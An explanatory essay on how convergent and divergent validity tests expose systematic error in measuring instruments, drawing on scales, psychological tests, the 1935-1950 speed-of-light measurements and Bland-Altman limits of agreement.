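# Convergent and Divergent Validity as Tests for Systematic Error in Measurement Instruments

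## Systematic error and the two tests that look for it

Researchers check a measuring instrument's convergent and divergent validity when they suspect that it errs in the same way every time. A simple example of such an error is a bathroom scale that adds 2 kg to every reading. If a person who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times, the readings might be 71.8, 72.3, 72.1, 71.7 and 72.1 kg, with a mean of 72.0 kg and a standard deviation of about 0.25 kg. The uncertainty of a mean due to scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so it is about 0.11 kg for five readings and about 0.025 kg for a hundred. But the mean of a hundred readings would still be about 2 kg too high.

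The *target* of a measurement is the object or property that someone wants to know about, such as a body weight. Some targets are *constructs*, properties that a theory defines and nobody observes directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. An *instrument* is any procedure that produces a reading of a target. Examples include thermometers, questionnaires, benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems for AI models) and AI models that grade the answers of other models. Averaging repeated readings reduces *random error*, which varies from one reading to the next, but not *systematic error*, which repeats in the same way.

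The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement science, defines systematic error slightly more broadly, as the part of the error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements. A scale whose weakening spring adds another 0.1 kg to its readings every month therefore has a systematic error too. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and its long-run average is generally assumed to be zero. Both definitions come from the third edition (2008) of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*. ISO/IEC's draft fourth edition, which went to a vote in April 2026, keeps an entry for each term.

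De Courtenay and Grégis (2017) explain in *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications* that repeating a measurement does not reveal a systematic error, because the causes of the error stay the same as long as the setup does. The deviation appears only when someone compares different setups or brings in outside information. Their example is an end gauge, a metal block that serves as a standard of length. Its length depends on temperature. A steel gauge of 100 mm is about 0.006 mm longer at 25 °C than at 20 °C, and no number of readings at 25 °C will reveal this. The person measuring has to know the temperature of the room and look up how much steel expands.

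### A model of a reading

A simple equation separates the ways in which an instrument can go wrong:

reading = offset + gain × target + effect of a nuisance factor + random error

In symbols, R = a + bX + cN + e. The offset *a* is an amount that enters every reading, whatever the target. The gain *b* is how far the reading moves when the target moves by one unit. A nuisance factor *N* is anything other than the target that affects the reading, and *c* is the strength of its effect. The random error *e* averages zero. Suppose, for the nuisance factor, that the sensor of an electronic scale drifts upwards by 0.2 kg for every degree above 20 °C. With random error left out, six scales would then give these readings for three people:

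| Scale | 50 kg person | 70 kg person | 90 kg person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (offset 0, gain 1) | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Offset of 2 kg | 52 | 72 | 92 |
| Gain of 1.1 | 55 | 77 | 99 |
| Gain of 0.5, offset of 35 kg | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Gain of 0, offset of 70 kg | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Temperature drift, room at 25 °C | 51 | 71 | 91 |

The scale with a gain of 0.5 is correct for a person of 70 kg, so checking it with that person alone would not reveal its error. The scale with a gain of zero is also correct for that person, but it reads 70 kg for any load, including a suitcase. Its fault is *insensitivity*, which means that the reading does not change when the target changes.

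Insensitivity can be harder to spot than this. Suppose the platform of the drifting scale has come loose from the sensor, so that the scale no longer responds to weight (its gain is zero and its offset is 70 kg), but the sensor still responds to temperature. The scale will read 69 kg in a room at 15 °C and 71 kg in a room at 25 °C. If a clinic weighs children in the cool room and adults in the warm one, the adults' readings will be higher, as they would be on a working scale.

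The model also gives the size of the systematic error. The *systematic error* entry in IUPAC's chemistry dictionary defines it as the mean of infinitely many repeated measurements minus the true value. Averaging removes *e*, and subtracting the target leaves a + (b − 1)X + cN. For the scale with a gain of 0.5, the error is 35 − 0.5X, which is +10 kg for the lightest of the three people, zero for the middle one and −10 kg for the heaviest. An instrument's systematic error can therefore vary with the target and the conditions.

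Whether an error is systematic also depends on what counts as a repetition. Five weighings within a minute all happen at the same temperature, so the scale's temperature drift affects each one equally. Weighings at irregular hours over a year happen at many temperatures, so much of the drift behaves like random error and averages out, leaving only the effect of the year's average temperature.

### Reliability and validity

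*Reliability* is agreement between repeated or very similar measurements of the same target. *Validity* is the extent to which readings depend on the target and not on something else. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed the two on a continuum. Agreement between two attempts to measure a trait is reliability when the methods are as similar as possible, and evidence of validity when they are as different as possible. Correlating one half of a questionnaire with the other half falls in between, but close to reliability. It is a slightly harder check than giving the same questionnaire twice, because the two halves contain different questions.

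In the model, the offset, the gain and the nuisance factor stay fixed across close repetitions, so reliability reflects only random error. A scale stuck at 70 kg gives the same reading every time. Real instruments can come close to this. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy. The ratings had a reliability of .82 but correlated only .13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test. Random error explains part of this low correlation, since the word-association test had a reliability of only .28. But two measures of the same trait with those reliabilities would still correlate at about .48 (the square root of .82 × .28). At least one of the two was therefore mostly measuring something other than courtesy, though we can't tell which from these figures alone.

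A nuisance factor can raise reliability. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, cite a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. This habit persists across items and sittings, so it makes the scores more consistent but a worse measure of reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to state how much of the variation in scores the construct accounts for, and objected to simply saying that a test "is valid". They admitted that one can usually only set bounds on this amount.

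### The two tests

*Convergent validity* is agreement about the same target among instruments whose errors have different causes. Take two instruments that report in the same unit and point them at one target. Apart from random error, their readings differ by

R₁ − R₂ = (a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)X + (c₁N₁ − c₂N₂)

If neither instrument has a systematic error, their measurements should differ only by random error. If the difference is larger than random error can explain, at least one instrument is wrong, but the difference does not show which. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that with psychological tests, the fault may lie in either test or in the way the theory formulates the construct.

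A difference of zero is harder to interpret, because equal errors cancel. Two scales from the same production line may both read 2 kg too high, so they will agree on 72 kg when the true weight is 70 kg. The test therefore needs causal independence, which means that no common cause other than the target would push both instruments to the same reading.

*Divergent validity* means that readings differ when targets differ, in the way that the differences between the targets require. Point one instrument at two targets, X and X′, and the readings differ by

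R′ − R = b(X′ − X) + c(N′ − N)

The offset cancels. If the nuisance factor stays the same, only the gain is left, and a gain of zero gives a difference of zero. The tester needs to know something about how the targets differ, which is often much easier than knowing the value of either one. For example, we can be sure without a correct scale that a person weighs more when holding a full suitcase. But knowing only the direction of the difference limits what the test can find. The scale with a gain of 1.1 puts people in the right order, so to detect its error the tester has to know that two of them differ by 20 kg rather than 22.

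Each test misses errors that the other can catch. Two scales that are both stuck at 70 kg agree perfectly about everybody, but weighing someone of a different weight reveals the fault. A scale that reads 2 kg too high gets every difference between people right, so only comparison with another instrument reveals the error. When instruments share no unit, as with most psychological tests, agreement usually means a correlation across many people. This is a weaker check because a correlation is unaffected by an offset or any positive gain, so the scale that reads 2 kg too high still correlates perfectly with an accurate one.

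### Where no trusted standard exists

Systematic error is easier to deal with in a bathroom scale, because the owner can check the scale against known weights. If it reads 22 kg for a certified 20 kg weight, and also reads 2 kg too high for a few other certified weights, the owner can subtract 2 kg from every later reading. JCGM notes that a correction can compensate for a systematic error once it is known. Calibrating against a standard is the better choice wherever it is possible, and the two tests then serve mainly to check the calibration.

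Many things that instruments are meant to measure have no known value to check the results against. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of questions about respiratory symptoms in children, for use in studies of air pollution or passive smoking. No objective measurement of respiratory distress exists, so researchers can only test the answers indirectly, by checking whether children and their parents give similar answers and whether the answers are related to measured lung function.

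Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem for psychological tests. They held that construct validity becomes the issue whenever nobody accepts any available criterion as fully adequate. They imagined checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings and asking why one easy-going patient was rated "rigid". The psychiatrist's reason was that the patient had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sample of rigidity than the test is, even if the rating is called "the criterion". Cronbach and Meehl preferred to treat the test and the psychiatrist as two fallible instruments and ask whether both respond to something in common.

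This problem first arose in physics. Testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way of measuring mass, and showing that the measurement is reliable requires a theory of mass. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) treats this circularity as one of the oldest difficulties in the field. Thermometers are the standard example. Different fluids expand at different rates as they warm, and nobody could tell which of them expands evenly with temperature without already having a thermometer.

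The solution came gradually. According to Cronbach and Meehl, people first judged temperature by touch and found that the expansion of mercury roughly agreed with it. They then found mercury more consistent than touch, since different observers got the same readings and samples of one material melted at nearly the same point. The thermometer, which people had first trusted because it agreed with touch, replaced touch as the standard. Tal recounts that experimenters in the mid-nineteenth century later compared thermometers with different fillings and chose air because of differences in how reproducible the results were.

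This history may not repeat itself for constructs. Tal doubts that questionnaires on well-being or quality of life can stabilise through the same back-and-forth, partly because deciding what counts as well-being involves ethical judgements that agreement between questionnaires cannot supply. That seems right to me as a limit on what the tests can settle, but questionnaires should still be tested, because one that gives everybody the same score fails under any definition of well-being.

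### Origins, and two meanings of "divergent"

The two tests took shape in psychology in the 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl's paper grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that set out to specify what evidence a test needs before publication. The committee's chief innovation was the term "construct validity". Four years later Campbell and Fiske required both convergent and discriminant validation and combined them in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. They did not claim the reasoning was new, and quoted the philosopher A. J. Ayer on the historian who trusts an account because numerous independent sources agree on it. In 1981 the philosopher of science William Wimsatt described a general version of the convergent test, which he called "robustness". As *Robustness and Invariance* (Fisher, 1993) summarizes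 it, Wimsatt asks researchers to approach a problem through several independent processes, look for what stays the same across them, determine the conditions under which it does, and explain the cases where it does not.

The terminology is still inconsistent. Campbell and Fiske wrote "discriminant", and psychologists use the word when measures of different traits correlate less than measures of the same trait. "Divergent" is often a synonym. Petersen (2024) lists "discriminant (divergent) validity" as a single type, while Simply Psychology's *Convergent Validity* describes "divergent" as the less accepted name. It is more useful to keep "discriminant validity" for the correlations between traits and use "divergent validity" for every case in which readings should differ because their targets differ.

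Cronbach and Meehl give an example of the wider sense that involves no second trait. Thurstone and Chave compared the scores of church members and non-attenders on their scale of attitudes toward the church. If the two groups had scored alike, the scale's validity would have been in serious doubt. Perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because some members are lukewarm and some non-attenders are friendly to the church.

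Discriminant validity is the case in which the change of target is a change of trait. Suppose that one questionnaire is about anxiety and another about academic ambition, that the two traits are unrelated, and that people also differ in how readily they agree with any statement put to them. Put all three on a common footing, with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation between them, and let the scores be

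anxiety score = 0.6 × anxiety + 0.8 × readiness to agree

ambition score = 0.6 × ambition + 0.8 × readiness to agree

The scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = .64, entirely because of the readiness to agree. If both gains are lowered to zero and the weight of the nuisance factor is raised to 1, each person gets the same score on both questionnaires, and the correlation is 1. The scores stay the same when the target changes from anxiety to ambition, so this correlation shows the same insensitivity as before.

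Campbell and Fiske recall that in 1920 Edward Thorndike found a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. He thought this was unreasonably high and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every separate rating. His argument depends on a guess about how strongly intelligence and voice quality are actually related. Related traits should produce related scores, so the correct correlation is not always zero. A low correlation is also weak evidence by itself that the measures are sound, because two columns of random numbers have a low correlation too, but fail the convergent test.

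## Choosing instruments whose errors have different causes

Two instruments can lack causal independence even when they look very different. Comparing them may then miss an error that they share.

In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists thought they had discovered a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it under electron and light microscopes, in several species, and apparently also in stained living cells. Biochemists purified mesosomes and tried to work out what they did. Most scientists now think the way researchers prepared their samples created the structures. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) discusses the case and calls such a shared step an inferential bottleneck. Switching microscopes could not reveal the error because it was already in the sample.

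Tests can share a source of error even when their conclusion is correct. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues argued that DNA is the substance that can turn harmless pneumococcus bacteria into virulent ones. They had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, molecular weight and response to enzymes. But all six came from material they had isolated and purified in the same way, and the chemical tests of the time could miss protein that made up as much as 5% of a sample. Critics suggested that a trace of protein was the real cause. Avery was right about DNA, but the critics had a point about the evidence, because testing an impure extract in more ways can't show that the impurity isn't responsible for the effect.

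Some shared assumptions are unavoidable. Two light microscopes, for example, depend on the theory of optics. Stegenga and Menon argue that a shared theory does no harm if it is so well established that nobody seriously doubts it. Shared assumptions are a concern when they have a real chance of being false.

### Errors should be independent, but readings should not

When two sound instruments measure the same quantity, their readings are correlated because the quantity is a cause of both. Suppose people's weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, and two scales have errors with a standard deviation of 1 kg, unrelated to each other and to the weights. The readings are R₁ = X + E₁ and R₂ = X + E₂, where X is the person's weight and E₁ and E₂ are the errors. Each reading has a variance of 15² + 1² = 226, and their covariance is 15² = 225, so the readings correlate at 225/226, or about .996.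 If one scale shows 90 kg, the other will almost certainly show close to 90 kg.

The instruments' errors should be independent. Among people who all weigh exactly 70 kg, a high reading on the first scale should not help predict the reading on the second. Stegenga and Menon state a similar condition for evidence about a hypothesis, which is that two results should be independent of each other if we assume the hypothesis is true, and also if we assume it is false.

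Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that good experiments often fail this condition. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid. Robert Brown saw it in 1827 in the pollen of one plant, then in other pollens, and then in powdered minerals. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited these observations as evidence that movements inside the liquid push the particles. Brown's pollen and mineral experiments shared the water and the way he suspended the particles, among other things, so if one experiment was misleading, the other probably was too. They therefore also fail William Wimsatt's weaker condition, that the failure of one method should not make the failure of another more likely.

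The mineral experiment was still useful because it ruled out the idea that some vital force in the pollen caused the motion. Schupbach proposes choosing each new method in this way, by naming a rival explanation for the results so far and looking for a method that would give a different result if the rival were true. Two instruments can then share most of their parts, provided that other comparisons check for faults in those parts.

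Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account fits experiments like Brown's, but doubts that it fits most cases of agreement among computer models. A simulated epidemic can end for reasons unrelated to any real disease, so the real effect of an intervention does not by itself explain why several simulations agree about it. She points out that the same is true of ordinary measurements, since a scale shows a person's weight both because the person has that weight and because the scale works. A list of rival explanations should therefore include ways the instruments could have failed together.

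### Calibration in a circle

Metrologists have a favourite story about two instruments that share the same errors. A retired sea captain in Zanzibar fires a gun at noon each day, timing it with a watch that he sets by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets his clocks by the captain's gun.

Suppose the watchmaker's clock loses ten seconds a day and the captain sets his watch by it just before noon. He fires the gun when the clock shows noon, so the watchmaker hears it on time and leaves the clock alone. After 30 days the gun is five minutes late, though it has agreed with the clock every day. Inspecting the gun and the clock would not reveal the problem, because they have no parts in common, but asking how the two men set them would, and so would comparing them with a time signal from outside the island.

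Suppose a researcher developing a new anxiety questionnaire tries out 100 questions and keeps the 20 that correlate best with an older questionnaire. A high correlation between the two questionnaires is then partly a result of how the researcher chose the questions. If the older one also measures people's readiness to agree with any statement, the new one probably will too.

### The speed of light, 1935 to 1950

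Physicists' measurements of the speed of light once agreed on a wrong value for more than a decade, although nobody had calibrated one apparatus against another. Bokulich and Bocchi recount in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* that physicists in the late 1920s were using many inconsistent values of the physical constants. Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist who compiled recommended values, listed three results for the speed of light in his 1929 survey: Michelson's 299,796 ± 4 km/s, Mercier's 299,700 ± 30, and Rosa and Dorsey's 299,710 ± 30. Birge corrected the last of these to 299,790 ± 10, which brought it close to both Michelson's result and the true value of 299,792.458 km/s, now exact by definition (NIST, *speed of light in vacuum*). A correction that improves agreement therefore isn't necessarily suspect.

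In 1929 Michelson began a more ambitious experiment in California. He reflected light from a rotating mirror to a fixed one and back. The rotating mirror turned slightly while the light was travelling, which displaced the image, and the size of the displacement gave the speed of light. Michelson died early in the experiment, but Pease and Pearson carried on and collected almost 3,000 readings over two years. Anderson and Hüttel later used a Kerr cell, which can vary the brightness of a light beam at a known rate. They sent light along two paths of different lengths and compared the phases of the beams when they arrived. After the war, Essen used a cylindrical resonator, Bergstrand used a Kerr cell over several kilometres, and Aslakson used radar.

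| Year | Source of the value | Speed (km/s) | Difference from the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommendation | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 ± 2 | +3.5 |
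| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

The true value is about four standard deviations from Birge's recommendation. The first four results also agree suspiciously well, lying within 5 km/s of one another even though three of them have uncertainties of 10 km/s or more. If the uncertainties are standard deviations and the errors were independent, four results would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. Birge made a similar point in 1957 about eight results that six investigators had obtained by four methods. Those results agreed about twice as well as their stated errors predicted.

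According to Birge, a new apparatus usually has many faults and at first gives a result far from the accepted value. The investigator keeps looking for faults "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!" Suppose that an apparatus has two faults, which lower its result by 25 and 17 km/s, and that its first result is about 299,750. The investigator corrects the larger fault and gets 299,775. This is close to the accepted 299,776, so the search ends and the second fault remains. Had the accepted value been 299,792, the investigator would have kept looking. The people using the mirrors and the Kerr cells shared this rule for when to stop looking for errors, even though the instruments had little in common.

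Birge also contributed to the problem. In 1934 he had already suggested 299,776 ± 4, based partly on preliminary data from the California experiment. When he later analysed the full data, he separated the readings into a sharply peaked "good" group and a flatter "bad" one, and took the uncertainty of ± 6 from the good group. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3 km/s, which would have put the true value only about 1.4 standard deviations away. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls the general problem a dilemma of safety versus precision. A narrow range is more useful but more likely to leave out the true value.

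Birge inferred the stopping rule afterward from the pattern of results, so his explanation is plausible but unproven. Overconfidence is a possible alternative. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. Overconfidence could explain why the true value fell outside the stated ranges, but not why the results were all too low by about the same amount, as the stopping rule predicts.

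### What broke the agreement

The agreement broke down when people began using radar to measure distances. Radar finds a distance by multiplying a signal's travel time by the speed of light, so a speed that is 16.5 km/s too low makes distances about 5.5 metres too short per 100 km. During the Second World War, engineers working on Oboe, a British system for guiding bombers, found systematic discrepancies that mostly disappeared when they replaced Birge's value with 299,787.6 km/s.

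Carl Aslakson ran into the same problem while adapting an American radar system, Shoran, for surveying. His radar distances did not match those from ground surveys. He looked for faults in the equipment and the calculations, and only as a last resort worked backwards from the surveyed distances to the speed of light. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently looked for a single multiplier that would bring the radar distances into line with the maps. The one she found implied a speed of 299,792.3 km/s. The discrepancy varied with distance, as it should if the assumed speed was wrong, whereas a constant delay in the electronics would have added the same amount to every distance. In terms of the previous section's model of a reading, the fault was in the radar's gain, not its offset.

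Ground surveys were a good comparison because surveyors had measured the distances without using the speed of light, so its accepted value could not have influenced their results. Bergstrand used a Kerr cell, as Anderson and Hüttel had, but got a much higher value, so the Kerr cell alone can't explain why the earlier results were too low.

### Could the new agreement be another circle?

The results after 1950 agree too, and the physicists who obtained them also knew what value to expect. Some philosophers think this worry applies to all measurement. According to *coherentism* about measurement, we can judge a procedure only by how well its results fit with theory and with other procedures, because nobody has separate access to the true value. Isaac (2019), who argues against the strongest conclusions of this view in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, attributes versions of it to Hasok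 Chang and Bas van Fraassen. Both draw on the circular problem faced by the first users of thermometers. Chang concludes that truth, as correspondence to reality, is "beyond our reach". If he is right, agreement between procedures may show only that people have adjusted them to one another.

Modern timekeeping has a similar loop. Metrologists calculate Coordinated Universal Time, the world's time standard, as a weighted average of many atomic clocks, giving more weight to clocks that have matched earlier values of the average. If most of the clocks drifted together, this rule would reduce the weight of a clock that stayed correct. However, metrologists also calibrate the ordinary atomic clocks against special caesium clocks, and Isaac thinks this ties the average to a regularity in nature.

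Isaac's reply to the coherentists rests on precision and on convergence, by which he means that procedures with different theoretical assumptions arrive at the same value. One of his examples is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron using oil drops, then divided the charge of a mole of electrons by that value. Brownian motion was Perrin's evidence but only a source of noise for Millikan, so a mistake in the theory of Brownian motion is unlikely to have led both to the same number.

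Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. Isaac argues that people can rescue a classification by redrawing its boundaries, for example by changing what counts as a rodent when guinea pigs turn out to be unusual. But they can't change the distance between two numbers. If nature is not stable at the point where we measure it, no convention will bring repeated measurements closer together. He notes that Millikan had four significant figures for Avogadro's constant in 1911 and physicists had at least nine by 2014.

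Precision alone does not answer the objection. The bathroom scale stuck at 70 kg is perfectly precise, but it reads 70 kg whatever the person on it weighs. The California experiment was unusually precise for its time, which is one reason Birge trusted it. Isaac asks for convergence as well as precision, but the results from 1935 to 1941 seemed to have both and were still wrong by about six or seven parts in 100,000.

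His argument works better as an account of how errors come to light. Someone whose repeated radar distances vary by 50 metres can't detect a discrepancy of 5.5 metres in 100 km, but it is obvious once the distances repeat to within a metre. As precision improves, people can detect smaller disagreements, so faulty procedures are less likely to keep agreeing by accident or adjustment. Birge's recommended value differed from Bergstrand's 1950 measurement by more than 60 times the uncertainty Bergstrand stated.

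A coherentist could correctly reply that a ground survey is just another procedure, so its agreement with radar is still only coherence. But someone testing an instrument has the narrower question of whether anyone adjusted these particular procedures to match each other. They can often answer it from the procedures' history, without settling which theory of truth is right.

Isaac also restricts his argument to quantities where the distances between values mean something, which excludes procedures that only sort things into categories or rank them. It is often unclear whether the difference between scores of 10 and 20 on a questionnaire is the same size as the difference between 20 and 30. Precision gives less protection in such cases, so it is more important to find instruments whose errors have different causes.

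### Tracing common causes

A practical way to look for shared causes of error is to list every step between the target and the reading for each instrument, then mark the steps that appear on more than one list. The following checklist covers the places where shared causes usually occur.

| Possible common cause | Questions to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and samples | Do the instruments share a component, a supplier or a preparation step? | Microscopes that all show a structure created by preparing the sample |
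| Surroundings | Do people use them in the same place and at the same time? | Two scales whose sensors both drift in a warm room |
| Calibration | What did someone set each instrument by, and what did they set that by? | The captain's gun and the watchmaker's clock |
| Theory | Which assumptions turn the raw signal into a reading, and is any shared assumption doubtful? | Two thermometers that both rely on mercury expanding evenly |
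| Data | Did people build or tune both instruments with the same data? | Two language models with much of their training text in common |
| Analyst | Who decided which readings to drop and when to stop, and did they know the expected result? | The speed of light before 1947 |

Each shared step should be checked for faults that would push both instruments' readings the same way, since only such a fault could explain why they agree. If a step could have one, the next instrument should do without that step. The list of possible causes will never be complete, because people can only write down the ones they think of. As Stegenga and Menon point out, avoiding a bottleneck requires being able to see it. To avoid theirs, the biologists who studied mesosomes would have had to suspect their own sample preparation.

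Sometimes the tester can't replace the shared step but can stop it from pushing readings in the same direction. When the shared step is an analyst who knows the expected result, the remedy is blinding. Someone outside the team adds a secret number to the data, and the analysts make all their corrections before learning it. They can't stop correcting when the result matches their expectations, because they can't tell whether it does. Physicists at Fermilab did this for a measurement of the muon's magnetism published in 2021. An outsider slightly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data, and each of six analysis groups worked with an additional hidden shift of its own. The team removed the groups' shifts only after every group had finished, and revealed the clock's true rate only after deciding to publish.

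Another remedy is to vary conditions so that an unwanted influence no longer acts the same way each time. In another experiment from 2021, physicists measured the gravitational pull between two tiny gold spheres. Larger objects moving outside the laboratory also pulled on the spheres, by amounts nobody could calculate. The physicists moved one sphere back and forth in a regular rhythm and looked for a pull that matched it. The outside objects did not move in that rhythm, so their pull became background noise.

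### How much a shared cause costs

Even after these precautions, instruments often keep some errors in common. A simple formula shows how much this reduces their value. Suppose that *n* instruments measure the same target, that the error of each has a variance of σ², and that the errors of any two instruments have a correlation of ρ (between 0 and 1). Since each instrument's systematic error is fixed, this correlation refers to the variation we would see if we drew sets of instruments at random from all those that we might have used. We can split each error into a shared part with a variance of ρσ² and a separate part with a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the instruments divides the variance of the separate parts by *n* but leaves the shared part as it is:

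variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of *m* instruments with fully independent errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of instruments:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five instruments with ρ = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. The table gives the effective number for other cases.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 2 instruments | 5 instruments | 20 instruments | Upper limit |
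|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand instruments are worth less than two independent ones.

Shared errors also make the readings look more accurate than they are. If one person steps on five scales whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg and a correlation of 0.5, the shared part of the error is the same in every reading. The readings differ only because of the separate parts, which have a standard deviation of about 1.4 kg. Someone who assumed that the scales were independent would divide this by the square root of 5 and report an uncertainty of about 0.6 kg for the average, when the real uncertainty is about 1.5 kg.

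Readings of a single target therefore can't reveal ρ. If the true values of some targets are known, the tester can calculate each instrument's error on those targets and correlate the errors. The tester should also check the average errors, because correlations don't detect an offset that all the instruments share. If no true values are known, the tester can trace the causes of error the instruments share, choose a plausible range for ρ and check whether the conclusion holds across that range.

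The formula assumes that errors are equally correlated between every pair of instruments, which is rarely true. If four scales from one factory have errors with a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to about 1.18 independent scales, and a fifth from the same factory raises this only to 1.19. An equally good scale with unrelated errors raises it to about 2.2, provided that the new scale gets almost as much weight as the other four combined. In a plain average of all five, the new scale gets only a fifth of the weight, and the effective number falls to 1.7.

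## Checking whether the instruments agree

Once a tester has two instruments whose errors have different causes, the next step is to point both at the same targets and compare the readings. Someone who looks at the readings first can usually find a standard of agreement that they meet, so the procedure starts with the standard:

1. Decide how large a difference between the instruments would matter in use, and write it down.
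2. Choose targets that cover the full range over which people will use the instruments.
3. Measure each target at least twice with each instrument, in random order.
4. Make sure that nobody who takes or corrects one instrument's readings has seen the other's.
5. Work out the difference between the instruments for each target, and compare it with the limit from step 1.

Step 4 guards against the stopping rule that Birge suspected in measurements of the speed of light. People most often skip step 1. *Assessing agreement between two measurement systems* (Stevens, Steiner and MacKay) cites two large reviews of medical comparisons in which more than 90% of the articles didn't state what difference would be acceptable.

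How much two instruments can acceptably differ depends on how people use the readings. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) gives the example of peak flow meters, which measure how fast a person can blow air out. If two meters were unlikely to differ by more than 10 litres per minute (l/min), a clinic could swap one for the other, because a difference that small would not change how doctors treat patients. If they could differ by 100 l/min, the clinic probably could not swap them.

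### Why correlation is not agreement

Many researchers report a correlation instead of the differences between readings, but a constant offset does not change a correlation. If one instrument reads 10, 20 and 30 for three targets and another reads 15, 25 and 35, the correlation is 1 even though the second instrument always reads 5 higher. A correlation measures how closely the points on a graph follow any straight line, whereas agreement requires them to follow the line on which both readings are equal.

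A correlation also depends on how much the targets vary. In Bland and Altman's peak flow data, two meters correlate at .94 across everyone, but at only .88 among people with readings below 500 l/min and .90 among those above. The meters can't agree less well in both groups than they do overall. The overall correlation is higher because people differ more across the full range, so the same disagreements are smaller relative to those differences.

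Two methods can correlate highly and still disagree by a large amount. Bland and Altman cite a comparison of two ways of estimating babies' gestational age, with a correlation of .85. When one method gave an age of 35 weeks, the other gave anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks. A significance test does not help, because it only tests whether the two methods are related at all, and methods designed to measure the same thing almost certainly are.

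### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman's alternative is to look at the differences directly. Bland measured the peak flow of 17 colleagues and relatives with a full-sized Wright meter and a smaller "mini" version. He took all the readings himself, to illustrate the statistics, so the results are not evidence about the two models in general. These are the first readings for six of the 17 people, in l/min:

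| Person | Wright meter | Mini meter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 516 | 520 | −4 |
| 8 | 442 | 380 | +62 |
| 9 | 650 | 658 | −8 |
| 14 | 478 | 477 | +1 |
| 15 | 178 | 259 | −81 |
| 16 | 423 | 350 | +73 |

Across all 17 people, the mean difference is −2.1 and the standard deviation of the differences is 38.8. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should lie within two standard deviations of the mean. This range gives the *limits of agreement*:

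−2.1 ± 2 × 38.8, or −79.7 to +75.5 l/min

A patient's reading could easily change by 70 l/min if the clinic switched to a different meter. The two readings were within 10 l/min of each other in only five of the 17 pairs. With so few people, the limits of agreement are uncertain (the lower one could plausibly be anywhere from −114 to −45 l/min), but even the narrowest plausible limits are too wide for clinical use.

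Judged by the mean difference alone, the meters would have seemed to agree almost perfectly. The mean difference can also make instruments seem to disagree when they agree closely enough to be used interchangeably. Bland and Altman describe two oxygen monitors with a small but real mean difference of 0.42 percentage points. They considered the limits of agreement, −2.0 to +2.8 points, narrow enough for doctors to use either monitor.

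Bland took a second reading with each meter, which lets us estimate how much of the disagreement is random. The differences between first and second readings had a standard deviation of 21.6 l/min for the Wright meter and 28.2 for the mini. Each difference contains two random errors, so a single error has half the variance, about 233 for the Wright meter and 398 for the mini. Together, these random errors should give the differences between meters a variance of about 631, or a standard deviation of 25. The observed variance is about 1,505. The remaining 874 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30 l/min and comes from disagreements that repeat for the same person. Person 15, for example, scored 178 and 165 on the Wright meter but 259 and 268 on the mini. At least one meter has a systematic error for that person. The average across people hides this error because other people's errors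 go in the opposite direction.

Stevens and colleagues think nobody should compare instruments without repeat readings. Otherwise the tester can't tell which instrument has more random error, and may reject a new instrument that is more precise than the old one. Bland and Altman acknowledge that even a perfect new instrument will disagree with an erratic old one.

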